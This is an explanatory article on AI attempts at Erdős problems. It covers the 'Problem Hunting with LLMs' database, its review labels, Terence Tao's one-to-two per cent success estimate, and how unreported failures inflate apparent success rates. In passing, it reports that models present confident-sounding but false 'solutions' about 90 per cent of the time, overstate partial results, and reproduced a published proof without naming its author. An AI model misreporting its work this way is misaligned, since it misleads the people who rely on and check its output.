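# The database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, and the reporting of failures

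## What are the Erdős problems, and what does it mean when one is listed as open?

An Erdős problem is a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised and that is listed on erdosproblems.com, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) or graph theory (the study of networks). Since late 2025, people have used the list as an informal test of whether AI systems can do new mathematics. In January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven published a database of AI attempts on the problems, including failures. Any success rate for these attempts depends on what "open" means, which is a weaker claim than most readers would assume.

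Erdős posed questions throughout his more than 1,500 papers and in letters to colleagues around the world. He often offered prize money, from $10 or $25 for some questions to thousands of dollars for those he thought hard or important, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In December 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev wrote in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that about 100 of the more than 1,100 problems on the list had a known prize.

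Problem #164, for example, concerns "primitive" sets of whole numbers, in which no member divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21. Erdős proved in 1935 that adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in such a set always gives a finite total. The problem was to determine whether the prime numbers give the largest possible total, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2023 that they do. Problem #143 is a related question about real numbers. Erdős offered $500 for a solution, and the problem was still open in December 2025.

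The Erdős problems vary widely in importance, so a report that AI has solved one may describe a major result or a routine exercise. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and an OpenAI model settled in May 2026, was famous. Many others had drawn little attention and took only modest effort to solve once somebody tried, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes.

Bloom began the list for his own use in early 2023, because he found it hard to keep track of which problems had solutions and which mathematicians had forgotten. He started with a couple of hundred problems and had ChatGPT write the code for the site. He chooses which problems to include. According to the site's FAQ, he accepts any problem that Erdős put on a standalone published list or offered money for, and usually leaves out passing questions at the end of technical papers. He also rewords statements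 he finds unclear or long-winded. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals, students and hobbyists formed around it.

The list keeps growing, so the counts depend on the date. On 31 October 2025 it held 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. In January 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, counted 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved. By August 2026 there were 1,217, with 652 unsolved, and a snapshot of 17 October 2026 in *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 1,221, with 645 unsolved. From October 2025 to October 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 156, but the number of open ones fell by only 40 because Bloom and the site's users kept adding new problems.

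### What the label "open" records

Under every open entry on Erdős Problems, Bloom includes a disclaimer that the status reflects his current belief and that literature he does not know of may settle the question. In his FAQ, he tells visitors not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is unsolved. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the chapters on Erdős problems in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), gave the working definition that others have since adopted. In practice, they wrote, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. The label therefore records the outcome of a literature search and doesn't show how many people have tried to solve the problem or how hard they tried.

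Such searches fail for ordinary reasons. Bloom's site introduced the problem numbers, so older papers don't contain them. A solution may also be in a paper with an uninformative title. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on #490 before finding a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős" that had settled it. Authors may also solve a problem without noticing. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, and Feng and colleagues judge that its authors seemed unaware they had resolved an Erdős problem.

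### The October 2025 episode

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney, then at Columbia University, was browsing the site one evening in October 2025 when he noticed #339, which seemed too straightforward to still be open. The problem starts from a set of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r of its members. It asks whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised it in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many to go through by hand. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 model, a screenshot of the problem's page, and the first query returned a reference to a solution.

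Sawhney then worked with Sellke, who was on leave from academia and working at OpenAI, to run the same search on every problem marked open, around 700 at the time. They used the same prompt for each problem, giving GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and telling it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. GPT-5 also filtered the responses. Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and easy to check, and that they saw no invented ones, although the model sometimes overstated partial results. The search found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more, so roughly one and a half per cent of the "open" problems had a solution in print that GPT-5 could find.

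Sellke's public post about the work accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found references that he personally had not known about. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing.

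Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and repeated them. The detailed account suggests the search was harder than that. For #515, a question about functions of a complex variable, the solution follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. For #1043, the answer is in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier German article, which GPT-5 translated. For #750, where the find was a partial result, GPT-5 supplied a short missing step between the published theorem and Erdős's question. GPT-5 read the literature skillfully, and its finds were useful to Bloom's site, but it did not solve ten unsolved problems. The November 2025 account, which Weil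 co-wrote, classifies the ten as literature search.

The episode also led Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others to note on the problem pages when GPT-5 or another model had searched for an existing solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the literature contains no solution. These notes are also an early example of people publishing AI failures because the failures were informative.

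### How a model attempts a proof, and how people check it

Producing a proof is a different task from finding an existing one. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a problem statement, a current model first writes out long intermediate reasoning, in which it tries techniques, works through cases and abandons approaches that fail. It then writes an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The techniques come mostly from the literature it was trained on, according to Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

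The people who prompt the model have some influence on the outcome. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, two friends in their early twenties, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems in December 2025. They noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price would then paste the proposed proof into a new session, ask for a check, and repeat the process until he got something plausible. Someone counting attempts by hand might count one problem treated this way as one attempt or a dozen.

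When a model fails to solve a problem, it rarely reports the failure. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped run a test of AI on unpublished research problems in February 2026, said that a model produces a confident-sounding "solution" 90 per cent of the time. A failed attempt looks much like a successful one until an expert in the field has read it, because a single false step invalidates a proof. Checking is limited by the time of the few experts who can do it.

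People checking a proof must find out whether it is correct, whether it answers the question Erdős meant, and whether somebody had already proved the result. Feng and colleagues, who tested a Google DeepMind system on the open problems, worked longer on the last two questions than on anything else in the project. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of #333 and said that, to the best of his and Price's knowledge, it was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an unsolved Erdős problem. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had resolved it.

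A correct AI solution to a problem that someone had already solved is a rediscovery, and it can be unclear whether the model worked out the argument or reproduced it from its training text. Researchers call the presence of a solution in the training text contamination, and it is hard to rule out from the answer alone. For example, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had intrigued them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though GPT-5 Pro found the paper when they asked it the question afresh.

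### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code. The author, human or machine, spells out the definitions, the statement and every inference, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows. Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which makes Lean attractive for AI output. Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely contains bugs, but expects cases where it accepts an invalid proof to be exceedingly rare and easy enough to recognise.

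The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Somebody has to translate the problem from English into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. Alexeev describes a formal version of #480 that required m to be non-zero where the problem needed n to be non-zero. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, found a counterexample that relied on this mistake. The proof was valid but had no bearing on the original problem.

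A Lean statement can match a listed problem exactly and still miss the intended question if the listed wording is faulty. One Friday night in late November 2025, Alexeev started Aristotle on several open problems, and by morning he had a Lean proof of #124. (He does not say how many problems it failed on.) When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a forum for Lean users whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. The error turned out to be in Erdős's own wording. He and three co-authors had formulated a conjecture in 1996, and shortly before his death he restated it with altered conditions, probably without noticing that the new version had a simple solution. Aristotle had proved the new version. The 1996 conjecture still appeared to be open, and Bloom's site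 has since changed its wording. Such results solve a problem only on a technicality, because they settle the statement as written but not the intended question.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a formally checked counterexample for #397, but the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lack of a Lean proof is weak evidence against an argument, because only a small part of research mathematics has been written in Lean so far. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem was 18 pages of prose, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

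### The position in mid-January 2026

After the false start with #333, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro by 4 January 2026 to solve #728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto had Aristotle certify the proof in Lean, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The solution was autonomous in the sense that the AI produced the mathematical argument, but Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods. More announcements followed within days, and a proof of #281, also from GPT-5.2 Pro, followed on 17 January.

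Dataconomy reported that 15 problems had moved from "open" to "solved" between Christmas and mid-January, and that 11 of the solutions credited AI. Tao, who kept a public record of AI contributions, listed eight problems on which models had made meaningful progress on their own. In a post of about 14 January, he wrote that the more of the work the AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. The fully autonomous solutions were short and largely followed a standard technique.

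All of these figures count successes. Anyone with a subscription could give a chatbot an open problem, get a bad proof and close the window, and nobody was counting how often that happened. Even in September 2026, Epoch AI could not say how many people had tried, on which problems, with which models or with how much computing. The number of attempts behind January's eleven credited solutions was unknown, and the only records were those that Ivanisvili and Seven were beginning to collect on their site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*.

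## What does the database record, and where does the figure of one to two percent come from?

The idea for *Problem Hunting with LLMs* came from Ivanisvili, a mathematician who had tried large language models (LLMs) on research questions before. According to *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025), he had shown on the social network X that GPT-5 Pro could produce a counterexample to a conjecture from 2013. Seven hosts the site from a personal account on GitHub, a service for sharing code and data.

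Ivanisvili and Seven take their Erdős problems from Bloom's website and a companion database that Tao and others maintain on GitHub, with formal statements and notes on progress. They also include questions from MathOverflow, a site where professional mathematicians ask each other questions. A success rate for Erdős problems therefore has to exclude the MathOverflow entries.

Outsiders can submit attempts, but only from the most capable models of the time. The about page names GPT-5.2 and GPT Pro from OpenAI, Gemini Deep Think from Google DeepMind and Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. Other models of comparable ability are also allowed. GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the attempts.

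Tao's own record of AI contributions is a wiki on GitHub. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that the wiki is selective and doesn't give the number of problems attempted, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. Ivanisvili and Seven wanted to document the failures as well.

### The nine review labels

Community reviewers can give an attempt one of nine labels. The table below paraphrases the site's definition of each label and adds a judgement on whether an attempt with that label could count as solving an open problem.

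| Label | Meaning | Could it count as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed | No community review yet | Unknown |
| Flagged | Not reviewed, but marked for attention | Unknown |
| Incorrect | Contains a mistake or invalid reasoning | No |
| Technicality | Addresses the statement as written but not the intended problem | Only in the most literal sense |
| Trivial | Follows immediately from known remarks or standard results | Debatable |
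| Partial | Some real progress, but far from a full solution | No |
| Plausible | Looks promising but is incomplete or unverified | Not yet |
| Accepted | Verified as correct, with a citation | Yes |
| Known | Reproduces a known result or counterexample | No, it is a rediscovery |

Only "accepted" is a clear success. Aristotle's proof of #124 would be a "technicality" because it settled only Erdős's faulty restatement of the problem, and the counterexample to #397 would be "known" because the problem is a variant of an olympiad selection question.

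"Trivial" is harder to classify. If a model shows that a problem listed as open on Bloom's site follows immediately from a standard theorem, some people would count that as solving it. The autonomous solutions of January 2026 mostly used standard techniques, so reviewers could disagree about whether to accept one or call it trivial, depending on how strict they are.

Whether a result counts as "partial" also depends on the reviewer's judgement. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao said that the models tended either to succeed or to fail, and were very bad at making partial progress. He added that mathematicians cannot evaluate partial progress in the way they can judge a complete solution.

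Different labels record whether a proof is correct, whether it is new, and whether it answers the right question. A correct proof of a published theorem could fit both "accepted" and "known", so anyone counting accepted entries needs to know which label the reviewers chose for such proofs. A label can become outdated if someone later finds the same result in an earlier paper.

The word "solved" is the easiest part of the site to misread. *Problem Hunting with LLMs* has a disclaimer that "solved" means only that the model produced output claiming a solution, whether or not anyone has checked it. If Williams's estimate of how often models produce a confident-sounding solution held for these attempts, counting "solved" entries would give a success rate of about 90 per cent, when the true rate might be one or two per cent.

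### How the figure arose

The figure of one to two per cent comes from a post by Tao (2026) on 17 January. He recommended the database project because people rarely publicise failed attempts, and he linked to its index page. "As one can see", he wrote, the true success rate on Erdős problems was "only on the level of a percentage point or two". He did not give the counts behind this figure or say whether he had divided by attempts or by problems. The database's about page gives no success rate and no totals for attempts, problems or accepted solutions.

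*GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, then presented one to two per cent as what the database showed, without this history. The rate was Tao's reading of Ivanisvili and Seven's site, but readers could easily have assumed that Ivanisvili and Seven had calculated it.

Tao had published almost the same number a few days earlier. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he estimated that only around one to two per cent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for current AI tools to solve with minimal human help. He made the estimate while discussing general trends in AI-assisted solutions, for which he referred readers to his GitHub record. He may have counted the entries on the new site before he posted on 17 January, or he may have looked through them and found that they roughly matched his earlier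 estimate.

The two statements also measure different things. The earlier one estimates the share of problems a model can solve, and the later one gives a success rate per attempt. The two figures would agree if people tried every problem once and the model never failed on a problem it could solve. Models do fail on such problems, so the success rate should be somewhat lower.

### How many solutions one to two per cent represents

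Tao put the number of outstanding problems at over 600. One to two percent of 600 is 6 to 12 solutions, which he considered an impressively large set of contributions despite the low rate.

The range agrees with the public counts from the same weeks. Tao's record had eight problems and Dataconomy counted 11 AI-credited solutions, which are 1.3 and 1.8 per cent of 600. Anyone could therefore have reached "a percentage point or two" in mid-January without consulting the database.

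This agreement is weaker support than it may seem. GPT-5.2 Pro produced several of the publicised solutions and most of the attempts in the database, so the two probably share some successes. Dividing by all the open problems also assumes that somebody had tried each one. If people had tried only 300, eight successes would mean a rate of 2.7 per cent.

The figure also depends on how reviewers label the solutions. On a list of 600 problems, they could lower it from two per cent to one by moving six entries from "accepted" to "known" or "trivial". Tao's wording, "on the level of", suits such an imprecise figure. It supports the claim that the great majority of attempts failed, but it cannot show whether one model was slightly better than another.

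### Easy problems and hard ones

A success rate of one to two per cent could mean that a model has the same small chance on every problem, or that it can solve a few easy problems and has almost no chance on the rest. In the first case, 100 independent attempts with a 1.5 per cent chance each would solve a given problem about 78 per cent of the time. In the second, repeated attempts would soon stop producing new solutions.

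Tao's account in January fits the second situation. The successes lay overwhelmingly near the easy end of the range, Tao wrote, and they did not yet suggest that the median Erdős problem was anywhere within reach. (The median problem is the one in the middle if all of them are ranked by difficulty.)

In the interview with Patel, he compared the problems to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high, others six or fifteen, and some cliffs a mile high. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction or crash. Once people set them loose, they still reach the tops of the low walls, but repeated jumps don't help with the cliffs.

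In the same interview, Tao gave some evidence for this. He knew of three separate efforts to have frontier models attempt every problem. They had produced minor observations and some existing solutions from the literature, but no further purely AI-powered solution. If a model had an equal and independent chance of one to two per cent on each of 600 problems, three passes through the list should have solved about 18 to 35 of them. A result of zero is very hard to reconcile with an equal chance on every problem, although Tao did not say which models these groups used or how long each model worked on a problem.

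Tao told Patel that in systematic studies an AI tool had a success rate of "maybe 1% or 2%" on "any given problem". The percentage makes more sense as an average over a list with a few easy problems and many hard ones. Read literally, his wording means that every problem is equally likely to be solved, which his mountain analogy and the three failed sweeps both contradict.

Erdős problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", Tao wrote in the caveats on his GitHub wiki, as The Decoder reports. Many of the easier ones had drawn little attention, so a problem that was open for 50 years before an AI solved it may not have had people working on it all that time. Most Erdős problems are also isolated questions, and Scientific American notes that solutions to the more obscure ones often go unnoticed.

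By March, people had solved about 50 of the problems with some form of AI assistance. Tao told Patel that almost all of these had basically no literature. Erdős had posed them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything up. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. This is useful work, and few experts would have had time to do it for hundreds of minor questions, but it is little evidence of how well AI would do on problems where specialists had already tried the standard methods.

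The way people use the tools also contributes to the concentration among easier problems. In his mid-January post, Tao described a spectrum that runs from autonomous proofs to difficult research papers, which mathematicians write by mostly traditional means, using AI for code, calculations, references or pictures. In between, people have models improve existing solutions or prove key steps of a larger argument. Autonomous attempts are cheap to run in large numbers, so they suit a long list of obscure problems. People who care about a hard problem are more likely to guide the model themselves. The link between autonomy and easy problems is therefore partly a selection effect, as Tao acknowledged, and not only a result of the models' limits.

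All of this describes January 2026 and the following weeks, and it soon went out of date. Tao expected people to try again after the next big advance in the models and to solve a few more problems. Later in the year, Liam Price got a solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, a newer model. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that the problem had eluded some prominent mathematicians, and that the model seemed to have used a method entirely new for problems of this kind. The unit distance result followed in May, and Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

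By autumn, even problems that experts had chosen for their difficulty were being solved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 problems, all open in August 2026, that its compilers chose as especially interesting and difficult. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them. That total includes any solutions that humans found without AI, so it isn't a model's success rate. Still, Tao's remark about the median problem clearly can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

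### How the design could raise or lower the rate

Even an exact count of the January entries would not give an unbiased success rate, because contributors choose what to try and what to submit. They may prefer problems that look manageable, which would raise the rate. The choice of problems can matter a great deal. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* mentions that Feldman and Karbasi gave GPT-5 Pro, an older model than GPT-5.2 Pro, five open questions in combinatorial optimisation, and that it solved three, a success rate of 60 per cent.

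The rate would also rise if contributors submitted only their promising answers, for example two out of twenty attempts. The database would then have the same bias towards good news that Tao hoped it would correct.

The rate mostly reflects GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time. That model probably did better than the average chatbot, and the admission rule excludes weaker systems, so the rate likely overstates what AI models in general could do in January. It also understates what later models can do. Gemini Deep Think and Opus 4.5 have far fewer attempts on the site, so one lucky proof could change the apparent rate for either by a factor of several.

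Review by volunteers can make the count of successes too high or too low. A reviewer may miss a false step or an earlier publication, although requiring a citation for accepted entries offers some protection. A correct proof in a specialised area may also wait a long time for someone who can judge it, and it does not count until then.

The success rate therefore depends on how unreviewed entries are treated. In an invented example, the site has 400 attempts, of which reviewers have checked 100 and accepted 6. Dividing by all 400 gives 1.5 per cent, which is too low if any correct proofs remain among the other 300. Dividing by the 100 reviewed attempts gives 6 per cent, which is probably too high, because reviewers have good reason to start with answers that look promising, and the "flagged" label exists to draw their attention to particular entries. The true rate would be between the two,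 and the database cannot show where until somebody reviews the rest or a random sample of them.

The site documents attempts by models, so its success rate is also a poor guide to what mathematicians could do with a model's help. Tao told Patel that by March people were solving some problems through long exchanges between several humans and several AI tools. One person might use a model to suggest a strategy, and another might use a different model to criticise it or search the literature.

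Finally, the about page does not specify how many times a contributor may run a model on a problem, how long the model may work or what the prompt should contain. If one contributor runs a model once and another runs it thirty times and submits the best answer, each may add a single entry. Unreported repeats make the success rate per attempt look higher than it is, while weak prompts have the opposite effect. Given what Price and Barreto noticed about wording, a contributor who truthfully described a problem as open in the prompt might record a failure on one that the same model could have solved.

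## Why do failed attempts go unreported, and how far does that distort the picture?

Ivanisvili and Seven rely on people to send in their failures, but an individual or company whose tool makes no substantial progress on an open problem gains little by reporting it. In his post of 17 January 2026 recommending the database, Tao called this one of the biggest statistical biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. Reported failures are also less likely than successes to go "viral" on social media, so people who follow the subject online see even fewer of them.

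### Why people keep failures to themselves

A failed attempt takes little effort to make but is tedious to report. A useful report would give the problem, the model, the prompt and the output, and an expert might have to read the output to confirm that the attempt failed. Other people would learn little from one such report, because a different prompt or a second run might have worked, whereas a correct proof settles the question permanently. It is therefore reasonable that some failures go unreported. Several hundred reports together would be very informative, but people deciding whether to write up a failure consider only their own.

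A company that runs its own system on a list of problems, by contrast, knows how many it tried and could easily publish the number. OpenAI has since given an approximate total for one large release. The obstacle is commercial. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that the industry's financial incentives reward "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement", which a failed run does not provide.

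Formal research can also omit failures. *From Solvers to Research* cites audits that found that many evaluations of AI agents leave out runs that failed, hit an error or never took place. Counting such runs differently could change the scores enough to matter.

People do record failures when the record helps the next user. TheoremDB, a shared database for Lean proofs, lets an AI agent log a proof step it tried, the outcome, and how much computing it took, so that a later agent can check the log before repeating the search. The notes on Bloom's site about unsuccessful literature searches serve the same purpose. Mathematics journals offer little equivalent, and Tao calls in his essay for new venues that would publish negative or partial results.

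### How much the missing failures can change a success rate

The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Suppose that a share p of all attempts succeed, that people report a success with probability r, and that they report a failure with probability q. The success rate among reported attempts is then

pr / (pr + (1 − p)q).

The numerator is the share of attempts that end as reported successes, and the denominator adds the reported failures. If the reporting rates r and q are equal, they cancel and the formula gives p, the true success rate. Low reporting therefore doesn't distort the success rate on average, as long as it is equally low for both outcomes.

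If 650 problems get one attempt each and the true success rate is 1.5 per cent, there will be about 10 successes and 640 failures. The table shows what a reader would see for different values of q, assuming people report every success. These reporting probabilities are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Share of failures that reach the reader | Successes seen | Failures seen | Apparent success rate |
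|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 640 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 320 | 3% |
| 10% | 10 | 64 | 13% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 10 | fewer than 1 | 94% |

If people report one failure in a hundred, the reader sees about 10 successes and 6 failures, and a tool that fails 98.5 per cent of the time appears to work more often than not. The last row adds the effect of sharing. If people pass on a reported failure only a tenth as often as a reported success, the share of failures that reaches the reader falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the apparent success rate rises to about 94 per cent.

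The two effects multiply, so together they can distort the picture extremely even if neither is extreme alone. At a true success rate of 1.5 per cent, there is 1 success for about 66 failures. If successes are a hundred times as likely as failures to be reported, the ratio among reported results is 100 to 66. If reported successes are also ten times as likely as reported failures to be shared, the ratio among shared results is 1,000 to 66.

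The middle rows matter for the database. If contributors submitted all of their successes and half of their failures, which would be impressive for a volunteer project, the measured success rate would still be twice the true rate. If they submitted only one failure in ten, it would be nearly nine times the true rate.

When so few failures are reported, the apparent rate also barely responds to real improvement. In the 94 per cent case, a tenfold rise in the true rate, from 1.5 to 15 per cent, would lift the apparent rate only to about 99 per cent. The number of successes would grow from about 10 to about 98, but ten times as many attempts with the old model would produce the same growth. Publicity about AI and Erdős problems probably attracted more people, so a rising count of solutions in early 2026 could reflect better models, more attempts or both.

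The formula leaves out failures that people announce as successes. According to Tao, Bloom's site had dozens of AI-generated proof submissions by August 2026. He thought many were likely to be correct, but no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of the submissions, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to judge. If users had posted the six visible failures in the example as proofs, a reader would see 16 claimed solutions and no failures until somebody checked them.

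### A comparison with drug trials

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, and in one case they could measure it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trials that never reach a journal, so its files can be used to count the trials missing from the published literature. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials, which had enrolled over 12,000 patients, with the matching publications. Of the 38 trials the FDA regarded as positive, 37 were published, but 22 of the 36 it regarded as negative or questionable were not. As a result, 94 per cent of the trials appeared positive in the publications, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's reviews.

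Unpublished trials explain only about half of that gap. Companies and researchers published 97 per cent of the positive trials and 39 per cent of the others, which gives an apparent rate of 73 per cent under the formula. The rest of the rise came from how the papers were worded. Of the 14 negative or questionable trials that were published, 11 presented the outcome as positive. Kevin Weil's post of October 2025 made the same kind of mistake when it presented ten results found in the literature as solutions of unsolved problems, and a complete list of attempts would not have prevented it.

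A positive antidepressant trial was about two and a half times as likely to be published as a negative one. A bias of that size would make a true success rate of 1.5 per cent look like only 3.7 per cent. The bias for chatbot attempts is very probably much larger. The antidepressant trials averaged more than 160 patients each, and a regulator knew about them, whereas a failed chat about an Erdős problem may be known to only one person, who may soon forget it.

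In medicine, the parallel to sharing is citation. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) examined how selective reporting and selective citation together make treatments for depression look more effective. A published negative trial can still have little influence if few later papers cite it, much as an honest post about a failed proof may attract no readers.

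### What Tao's wiki can and cannot show

Tao's wiki record of AI contributions to Erdős problems is the closest thing to a public register of results, but he warns there that the negative results are highly incomplete. *From Solvers to Research*, of which Tao is a senior author, took the figures in the table below from it. By early September 2026, the wiki carried a notice that it was no longer updated and that its latest data were from 30 June.

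| Category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, no comparable literature found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, comparable literature found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
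| Literature search | 77 | AI-assisted search for earlier work |
| Formalisation | 184 | A proof or result written in a language such as Lean |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with exposition |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

Dividing the 57 standalone problems by the 650 or so that were open gives 9 per cent, but not a valid success rate, because failed attempts go unreported and the right denominator is unknown. Nor is 57 a count of solved problems. According to the survey, one problem can appear in several categories, and the entries mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones.

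An entry can also change category when someone finds an older paper. The standalone and "alongside literature" groups both contain problems for which nobody knew of comparable work at the start. Together they list 81 problems. Comparable work later turned up for 24 of them, about three in ten (slightly more if some problems are in both groups), and it may still turn up for some of the remaining 57.

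The wiki allows a rough check on how many failures go unreported. The three efforts that Tao described to Patel in March, in which models attempted every problem, must have involved at least 1,800 attempts, nearly all of them unsuccessful. The wiki's three categories with little human involvement contain 124 records in total, including successes. Even if all 124 were failures from those three efforts, the wiki would list fewer than 7 per cent of the attempts. Private attempts by individuals would lower the share further. The 1 per cent figure in the worked example is invented, but not absurd.

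A team can publish its failures as a single total in a paper, without a separate record for each problem, so a missing entry on the wiki does not always mean that a failure went unreported. For calculating a success rate, that total is as useful as hundreds of individual entries, and it takes far less work to provide.

### Other information missing from the evidence

In July 2026 Tao returned to the subject in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version, mostly assumes that AI will become good at research mathematics and asks what mathematicians should then value. Before making that assumption, Tao explains that the public evidence about AI's abilities is hard to use because most of it does not come from controlled conditions. His first complaint is reporting bias, and he adds that announcements often leave out the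 costs, the amount of human guidance and the degree of contamination.

He sets this out with a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some non-trivial success rate. The conjecture can be weak or very strong depending on how each "some" is specified. The announcement of a single solved problem identifies the tool and the task but usually omits the expense and the success rate, which a mathematician would need to know before relying on the tool.

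The effort behind a proof includes the number of attempts as well as the computing power. A company that publishes one proof may have run its system once or a thousand times, and readers can't tell which from the proof. Even a complete list of problems, including every failure, would be misleading if one system had minutes for each problem and another had days.

Human guidance is harder to record because it comes in many forms. A person may choose a promising problem, supply a definition or a reference, pick the best of several drafts, correct a misreading or write the final text. The wiki classifies this involvement only as "significant" or "non-significant". *From Solvers to Research* recommends recording what people did at each stage. Without that record, readers can credit the model alone for a success that depended on an expert's hint, and reporting more failures would not correct this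 error.

Contamination affects what a success means, because a recalled proof is weak evidence of how the model will do on the next problem, which may have no published solution.

For better evidence, Tao pointed to First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never put online. Four AI systems, using models publicly accessible in late May 2026, attempted all ten problems in its second batch, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. That total combines all four systems, so no single system necessarily solved seven, and every problem was already known to have a solution. Still, the results included every failure, and the success rate was far above 1 or 2 per cent. Epoch AI had a similar aim with FrontierMath Erdős, which it created because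 the Erdős problems had become a central but rather informal benchmark.

### Whether people overestimate AI as a result

Tao's argument shows that a success rate calculated from public announcements will be too high. It does not establish that the public overestimates AI's progress in mathematics, because many readers discount announcements or ignore them.

Tao has remarked that one crowd wants success stories and another wants to dismiss all progress. In his congress essay, he also complains that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be. Reporting bias serves both crowds. Enthusiasts can quote the successes without mentioning the failures, and sceptics can cite the missing failures as grounds for ignoring genuine successes, even though a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it.

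Selective reporting can even make people think less of what AI has done. The early successes were mostly on easy problems, and those were the ones people heard about. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom recalls that some people had wrongly concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and unsolved only because nobody had tried. In response, he published his "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April 2026, including the unit distance problem, for which Erdős had offered $500. Bloom expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and was surprised when OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem a month later.

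Forecasts give a more systematic test because forecasters have to give a number. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The main exception was company leaders, who were only a little too optimistic.

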